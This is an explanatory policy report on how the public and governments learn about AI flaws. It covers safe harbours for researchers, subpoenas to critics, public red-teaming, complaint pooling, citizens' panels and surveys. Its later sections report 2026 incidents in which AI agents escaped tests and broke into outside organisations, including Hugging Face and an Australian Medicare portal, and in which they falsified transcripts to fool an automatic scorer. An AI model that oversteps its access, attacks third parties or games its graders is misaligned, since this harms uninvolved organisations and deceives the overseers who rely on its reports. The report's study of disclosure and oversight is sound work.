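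Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need somewhere to report what they find. In 2023 researchers discovered that ChatGPT, if told to repeat one word forever, would eventually print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. But similar flaws may affect several companies' models, and no central body warns the other companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme at each developer with legal protection for those who use it, and a coordinating centre to alert everyone affected. The programmes would cover any serious flaw in a model's behaviour, not just the security bugs for which companies already pay rewards.

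Developers and legislators have adopted only parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its promise not to sue to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper. The EU's Code goes further, with signatories promising no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators they give access to after a model's release, on conditions such as not misusing users' data. Signatories also normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, the wording seems to leave out researchers the company never accepted, and Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. In California, Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators alongside protection for whistleblowers, but SB 53 includes only the whistleblower protection.

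### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Critics who do no testing can also come under pressure. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. It sent them as part of its defence against a lawsuit in which Elon Musk was trying to stop it from changing its non-profit structure.

One of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Another subpoena went to the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' policies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with every journalist, congressional office and former employee it had spoken to about OpenAI's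 restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and said this raised reasonable questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. He said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great".

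OpenAI was entitled to ask whether its opponent in court was secretly paying its critics, but its request for messages about a state safety bill went well beyond that. A small group has to hire a lawyer to respond to such a request, even if the request has no merit and the group has nothing to hide. Johnston also said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the subpoena.

American critics have some protection. A federal court must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and can make the party that sent it pay the recipient's legal fees. Under a line of cases that began with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the First Amendment can also protect an association's membership list and internal discussions from compelled disclosure.

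Critics have stronger protection if a company sues them directly. California and many other states have laws against SLAPPs, lawsuits meant to silence people on public issues, which let defendants seek an early dismissal and recover their costs. In 2024 a federal judge used California's law to dismiss X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts from the site for its research. X alleged a breach of its terms of service, but the judge found that it was really punishing the group for its criticism. An EU directive, which member states had to put into law by May 2026, provides similar protection in cross-border cases.

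These laws generally do not help someone who is subpoenaed but not sued. Encode and the Midas Project could have asked a court to cancel OpenAI's demands, but would have had to pay their lawyers first and hope to recover the money afterwards. Legislators could reduce this burden by requiring a company that subpoenas a non-party about its public advocacy to show beforehand why it needs each kind of document, and to pay the costs if it asks for too much.

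## Public tests, citizens' panels and surveys

Few people will ever evaluate AI models professionally or run a campaign group, but anyone can look for flaws in a chatbot at a public event or report a bad experience. Some people are also invited to join a citizens' panel or answer a survey. Developers and officials can learn from these activities what the public has noticed and what it wants, but the activities do much less to help the public make a developer respond.

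### Public red-teaming

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, the world's largest annual computer security conference, tried to make leading developers' language models misbehave, which security specialists call red-teaming. The White House had announced in May that the developers would take part. Researchers who attended the event also studied three other public exercises and interviewed 28 people who did red-teaming professionally, as amateurs or in education.

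Interviewees usually saw the purpose of feedback as either *instrumental*, to help a developer improve its product, or *deliberative*, to help people discuss how AI affects their lives and hold those in charge to account.

Adversarial Nibbler, a competition launched in July 2023, mainly produced instrumental feedback. Participants looked for prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures, and described what was wrong with each result. A developer could use these prompts and descriptions to find gaps in its safeguards. An event held in February 2024 in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, was mainly deliberative. Participants explored everyday uses of AI, attacked AI systems, and reflected on what the systems' failures might mean for their community. DEF CON combined instrumental feedback with deliberation.

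A single test failure can show developers what to fix and give the public an issue to debate. In the AI Democracy Project of January 2024, experts tested five leading language models for election misinformation. If a model gives the wrong closing time for a polling station, the developer can correct the answer, but voters may still want to discuss whether chatbots should answer such questions at all.

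Organisers could persuade companies to take part and could publicise what participants found, but they had no power, in Hohfeld's sense, to order a repair. One AI ethics specialist in the industry told the researchers that outsiders do not know how even ordinary thumbs-down reports affect the retraining of models. A student who had taken part in a community event worried that companies wanted participants' data more than their opinions, and that the event made the companies look good, but she had no way to check whether she was right.

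A participant in Tulsa thought the organisers had given beginners too much at once. Even skilled participants can test only the models a company brings, so public red-teaming reveals nothing about unreleased models.

### When complaints become evidence

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained on social media that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that likes and reposts of these complaints served as a rough count of how many people had encountered the same problem.

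At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to follow long conversations with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these stories, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. This problem was probably harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that the lack of a total number of cases also contributed, since readers saw only individual stories.

Social media favours funny or shocking faults, so Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic method called *aggregated individual reporting*. People affected by an AI system report specific experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The researchers know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

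Pooling complaints can reveal a pattern that no single complaint would show. Suppose a regulator collects complaints about a chatbot with a steady number of users. In a normal month, 20 people complain that it told them to stop taking prescribed medicine. Some misread the answer and others asked a misleading question, so one complaint proves nothing about the system. In the month after an update, 40 people make this complaint. If complaints arrived independently at the old rate, the chance of 40 or more in a month would be about 1 in 19,000, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

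Those 40 complaints justify an investigation, but they do not establish the cause. A news story may have prompted more people to complain, or a competitor may have organised a campaign. The regulator would need to read the conversations and ask the developer what the update changed. If 30 of the 40 people had used the chatbot in Portuguese, the regulator could start with the chatbot's Portuguese responses. It would also need a high threshold for investigating if it tracked many kinds of complaint. With 1,000 kinds, each averaging 20 complaints a month, a threshold of 30 would cause about 22 false alarms every month.

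Two American systems handle reports from the public differently. Health agencies monitor VAERS, a database of reports about vaccines, for side effects that occur unusually often. Analysis of these reports helped show that heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the financial company concerned, which must respond to the person who complained. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together.

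People who report a problem with a frontier model would benefit from a right to a reply and from someone having a duty to look for patterns in the reports. California's public reporting channel provides neither, and it accepts only reports of critical safety incidents.

A developer that runs the system itself knows exactly when it changed a model and can withdraw a bad update, but it can also keep the findings to itself. An outside organisation can publish the findings or go to court, but it may run out of money, and the developer need not act. For example, the non-profit Mozilla collected reports from YouTube users about recommended videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had led it to change its algorithm.

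The reports are a biased sample. People who are busy or have never heard of the system will not use it, and others may file false reports.

### Citizens' panels and how much they decide

A citizens' panel brings together a varied group of people and gives them time and information before asking what they recommend. Most of them have no particular grievance, whereas complaints come from people who have already noticed a problem.

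The Swiss technical university EPFL held a citizens' panel on AI in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 said they were available for all four days. A weighted lottery chose 40 of the 177 volunteers. The weighting was necessary because 49 per cent of the volunteers had higher education, compared with 44 per cent of everyone who answered. In the final group, 37.5 per cent did. Weighting could not correct for whatever led about nine-tenths of the people invited not to respond.

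The 40 members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and drafted about 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow ethical rules, and a role for citizens in assessing how well Switzerland carries out its AI strategy. The members did not propose that developers publish risk assessments or let inspectors test unreleased models, perhaps because they had only four days to discuss AI in general.

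The organising centre had a stake in the subject. One of its professors gave the opening presentation, and one of the proposals calls for lasting funding for AI research and lists EPFL among its examples. Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That rating may be accurate, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what an introduction left out.

The centre calls the proposals a working basis for academic and political reflection, and its report records no commitment by any public authority to act on them. An official assembly would be more likely to get a response from public authorities. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)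 shows that the committee was still asking for one in June 2026.

Companies have commissioned panels too. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. The participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks. They were more willing to accept agents in medicine or finance if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action.

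Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists these findings but names no product that Meta changed because of them. The chief AI officer of Cohere, another of the six, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which a company can say about almost any result without changing anything.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for such cases, the Democracy Levels, which measures how much decision-making power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The paper's example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people. The table applies the scale to the danger thresholds in a developer's safety framework.

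| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company sets its own thresholds |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel recommends thresholds, and the company uses the advice as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a decision that applies unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | The panel's thresholds apply unless the board rejects them under published rules |
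| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the panel's thresholds if this is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions, and binds | A panel meets whenever the company plans to release a more capable model |
| L5 | Decides when and how such processes run, with checks and balances | Democratic institutions decide when panels meet and what they cover |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums on AI at L1. They tentatively give the same level to a 2023 project in which members of the American public helped write principles for an experimental Anthropic model. Anthropic later used one clause from that project in training a model it released, so the project had a small but real effect on a developer. The Swiss assembly barely reaches L1, because no authority had asked for its advice.

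A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 because it makes binding decisions about individual social media posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. They warn that giving power to a poor process can bind an organisation to a bad decision.

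For frontier AI, informing the participants would be the hardest part. A panel with binding power over danger thresholds would depend on the developer for evidence about its models, so it would need its own experts with access to the models. It would also need power that the developer could not later withdraw. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies should not wait for governments, which are slower and know less about the technology. But without a law to prevent it, a company that voluntarily gives a panel power can usually take it back, much as Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause.

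### A global consultation through chatbots

Panels are small and take months to organise. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes starting with something much bigger and faster. Writing in August 2026, she points out that ChatGPT alone had passed a billion monthly users, and that no government has ever been in two-way contact with so many people.

Landemore's plan has three stages. First, AI companies' chatbots would ask people around the world what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution within months. Next, people would discuss the issues online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would lead up to a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the text. No court could enforce it, but Landemore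 hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

The first stage is technically feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. This shows that a company can collect answers on a large scale, but not that a model would summarise them fairly.

The companies would have even more control over this consultation than over the ones Lazar and Pascal criticised. Besides influencing the questions, they could choose which users saw them and run the models that combined millions of answers into one text. Asking "What do you want AI to do for you?" will produce a different constitution from asking whether anyone should build more powerful models at all.

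Landemore concedes that users may not represent humanity, that models tend to narrow the range of moral views, and that if a single model drafted the text, outsiders would have no independent record to check. She suggests having several models debate the text to create a record of their disagreements, though a few companies would still control the models. She also argues that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions without declaring them void.

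That comparison is weaker than it looks, because women knew they had no vote and could campaign for one, whereas someone whose answer a model has misrepresented may never find out. The later stages could correct the draft, but only if somebody pays for them and the companies do not treat the first draft as final.

An independent body could reduce the danger by writing the questions, keeping the original answers and producing the summary. The companies would only deliver the questions. Before using a model to summarise the real answers, the body could test it on 1,000 invented ones, including 300 demands for a ban on more powerful models, and check whether the draft summary reflected those demands. It would also have to reach people who avoid chatbots, since they may have the strongest objections.

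### What surveys show about public demand

Ordinary surveys can reach people without using the companies' products. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five per cent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. The result does not show what kind of regulation they wanted, and some may have been thinking of children's use of chatbots and others of catastrophic risks.

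Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Of the respondents, 89 per cent supported requiring companies to publicly disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before deployment, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. The survey is good evidence that publication duties are popular, but it is easy to support disclosure when nobody mentions its drawbacks, such as helping an attacker or a competitor.

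Support tends to be lower when people have to choose between two aims. In August 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 59 per cent favoured strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 per cent favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. Different surveys are hard to compare, but the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested eight versions of a question about federal oversight on one sample of 1,007 likely voters, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The institute favours regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the range is useful evidence of how much wording matters.

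People can also want regulation without trusting the regulator. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) asked how much confidence people had in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively". Of 5,119 adults, 67 per cent had little or none, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), and 59 per cent lacked confidence that companies would act responsibly. If the Annenberg and Pew samples describe roughly the same population, at least 32 per cent of Americans must both want more regulation and doubt that the government can do it well. These people might be especially interested in checks on the regulator.

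People agree less about who should regulate AI. A Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025) found that eight in ten voters wanted careful development but were divided on this question. In the Swiss survey, 31 per cent said their government should have the main responsibility and 27 per cent did not know.

Surveys like these measure what people want, which matters in deciding how much danger to accept, but not how well people can judge evidence. Someone who supports publishing test results may not know whether catching 97 of 100 planted flaws is reassuring. To test this ability, a survey would have to show respondents the result, explain how testers had planted the flaws and ask what they conclude from it.

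The forum on AI agents was a Deliberative Poll, which tries to measure informed opinion by surveying people before and after they read balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups. For a later forum on AI wearables, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) also surveyed a control group that did not deliberate. If a scandal in the news raised support for a publication duty from 50 to 58 per cent in the control group, while support among participants rose from 50 to 65 per cent, the estimated effect of deliberation would be 7 percentage points, not 15.

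A slanted briefing could change people's opinions, so even a well-measured change does not prove better judgement. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab therefore asks outside advisers to check its material. It has applied the method to regulation as well as products. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. That law applies to algorithms that help to decide matters such as housing and health care, so the poll did not cover what the public should know about frontier developers.

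## How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents escaped from several tests and training runs and broke into the computers of uninvolved organisations. These cases show how long outsiders may wait to hear of a break-in, and four have dates that can be compared.

| Incident | Date | Who discovered it | Who disclosed it | Days until a government knew | Days until the public knew |
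|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 5 at most | 5, or 10 to learn whose agents they were |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September; the prime minister told the public on 24 September | 84 | 98 |
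| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic on 30 July | No later than the public | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Google model enters three companies' systems | May | Unclear | The press, then Google, in September | No later than the public | 93–152 |

The ranges for Anthropic and Google are wide because some dates give only the month. The Australian figures mix two time zones, since it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent gained access. By Australian dates, the government waited 83 days to find out and the public waited 97.

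### The victim spoke first

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

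On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own test systems, where they found login details for Hugging Face. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel these, they learned that it already had. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

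In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but the alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to its technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of a server. They took it offline, told the software's maker about the flaw, and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also said that the managers responsible for detecting incidents had not understood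 that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

Outside pressure probably helped bring out the details. On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report while others in the industry were publicly demanding details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face published its own account first, on 29 July, and included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical and noticed that it left out the instructions the company had given its agents. Without those instructions, outsiders cannot tell how far they pushed the agents towards cheating.

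### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at the company, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work.

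In July, OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. The investigators corrected this account. They found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could hide how they had got those answers. This is more worrying than an attempt to steal the answers, and the public might not have learned it from OpenAI alone.

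The terms, however, were narrow. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although the investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, it had taken out nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs, and they did not see its report before publication. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they also agreed not to ask whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore depends on OpenAI's word. The company was candid in describing them, but it also chose which mistakes to describe.

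One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the investigators' report posted on the forum LessWrong, called for "NTSB-level access", referring to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. An airline cannot tell that agency which week of events to examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants something similar for the worst AI incidents, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigation, running the models involved and analysing their training data.

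### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

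By Australian dates, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, and the public five days after that.

The first delay was a failure of monitoring, as OpenAI found the breach only while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. The second delay was deliberate. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is a weak reason for waiting a month, because Services Australia had its own server logs and could have helped to establish the facts.

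OpenAI eventually sent an email, at 2.42am, to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later. Kwon said his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

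The government also caused delays. Services Australia rated the incident as low-impact, and nobody told the country's AI Safety Institute until 19 September. The day before, the agency's security chief had written that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. The government would have learned of the incident sooner under a legal duty to report, but officials might still have kept it from the public.

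OpenAI has since reported at least one incident faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had informed New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, and he credited that speed to monitoring training in real time.

### Company reviews, journalists and a government tester

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations, as Engadget noted. The breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both announcements came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. That attack may have prompted the companies to search their records, or it may have made them willing to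 reveal what they already knew, but outsiders cannot tell which.

Journalists exposed two more cases. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a security test. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the small Ukrainian news site bzh.life, dates these events to May. It also calls them the first known case of their kind, which seems to be wrong because Anthropic's earliest breach was in April. Mission Local reports that Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website, also in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

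The UK AI Security Institute learned from its own tests rather than from a company or a journalist. On 28 September it reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. In 29 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks were all simulated, so they had no victims. The government had the results as soon as its testers did, and the public could read them 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. But the institute could test only the model OpenAI provided, and its tests would not have revealed what other agents were doing inside the company.

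### Whether a report was clearly required

Three state laws require critical safety incidents to be reported, but only California's was in force in 2026. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare breach injured anyone, so only the law's clause about a model deceiving its developer could apply. An incident must meet all three elements of that clause.

| Element | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
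|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Probably | No published sign of it |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke the deception | Probably | Not reached |
| It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Hard to argue |
| Was a report clearly required? | No | No |

In July, Arnold and Llerena worked through these elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), but could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, which a court might not regard as part of OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The second element is easier to meet,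 because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception.

Arnold and Llerena thought the third element would be the hardest to satisfy, since the attack did limited damage and was a long way from mass injury. There is a reasonable argument that it was satisfied, because the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and this incident involved both. A cautious company could have reported it, but the law did not clearly require OpenAI to do so.

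Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The investigators published their evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days later. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill records that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Without that change, losing control of the agents might have been enough to meet the threshold.

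In the Medicare breach, the agent bypassed the controls on an Australian government server, but nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI. Even if the breach had qualified for reporting, the report would have gone to California, not Australia.

A clearer duty to report the Hugging Face attack would not have informed anyone much sooner, because OpenAI went public the day after it linked the attack to its agents. A duty to report containment failures inside the company could have made more difference. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over a server. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even with the shorter deadline, an official would have had to understand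 the report and act on it within three days, which would have been difficult with the brief summary that the state laws require.

European officials were no better informed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The model that did most of the attacking never went on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and it is disputed whether the Act covers models still in testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, has since been released, so the AI Office has a stronger argument that the Act covers it.

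Benifei's complaint about the source of the news is more convincing than the complaint about its speed. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a first report on a cybersecurity breach, so a report filed on time could have arrived after the blog post. But it would have given the AI Office its own account of the attack, which could have included more than OpenAI made public.

### What public bodies obtained

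The public learned the most from the Australian inquiry. Sam Altman declined to appear, but Kwon flew to Sydney and began the hearing on 6 October with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He explained the delay and disclosed that OpenAI was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

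Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government had meanwhile set up a taskforce and begun a forensic investigation. Almost 100 pages of the government's messages became public on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. They revealed the government's delays, which ministers had less reason to publicise. They did not include OpenAI's internal communications between 12 August and 10 September, so the public still has only Kwon's explanation for that month. The government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

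American bodies had more ways to demand records but had less to show the public. Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). That month Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from the company "to little avail". On 5 October the New York City Council heard from AI companies and recently departed employees, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). A council hearing lets insiders speak in public, but the city does not regulate frontier developers.

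The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the subpoenas cover documents on incidents and safeguards and some marketing material, and that the FTC also plans to question senior executives.

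The FTC could use the marketing material to compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. It would have more trouble penalising a company just for accidentally hacking a third party, since neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia was misled as a customer.

Attorneys general from fifteen states also told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Alabama's sent a subpoena, and California's announced an investigation. In October eight states sued the company under consumer protection laws. Subpoenas and lawsuits can force OpenAI to hand over the internal records that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. However, investigators normally keep such records confidential unless they bring a case, so the public may not see them for years. In their November Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California's unfinished tasks still included getting enough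 information about serious incidents to the government.

### Incidents that nobody has found

All these delays concern incidents that somebody noticed and made public. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Nobody knows how many more cases there have been.

The missing cases make the average delay look shorter than it is. If an agent broke into a company in June 2026 and nobody finds out until 2028, that delay is not in the table. The dates also cannot show that such incidents became more common during 2026, because the companies searched much harder after July.

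Comparisons between companies are unreliable for the same reason. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records, and a company that searches less may find fewer incidents and so look safer. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government systems. This is reassuring only if the search was good at finding such breaches, which outsiders have not been able to test.

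Public bodies could roughly estimate how many incidents a developer's review missed if victims reported which ones they had noticed before the developer told them. Suppose the review finds 100 break-ins. Victims independently discover 10, and 5 of those are also on the developer's list. The review caught half of the incidents that victims noticed, which suggests a total of around 200. The real total would probably be higher, because clumsy break-ins are easier for both the developer and the victim to spot, and subtler ones may appear on neither list.
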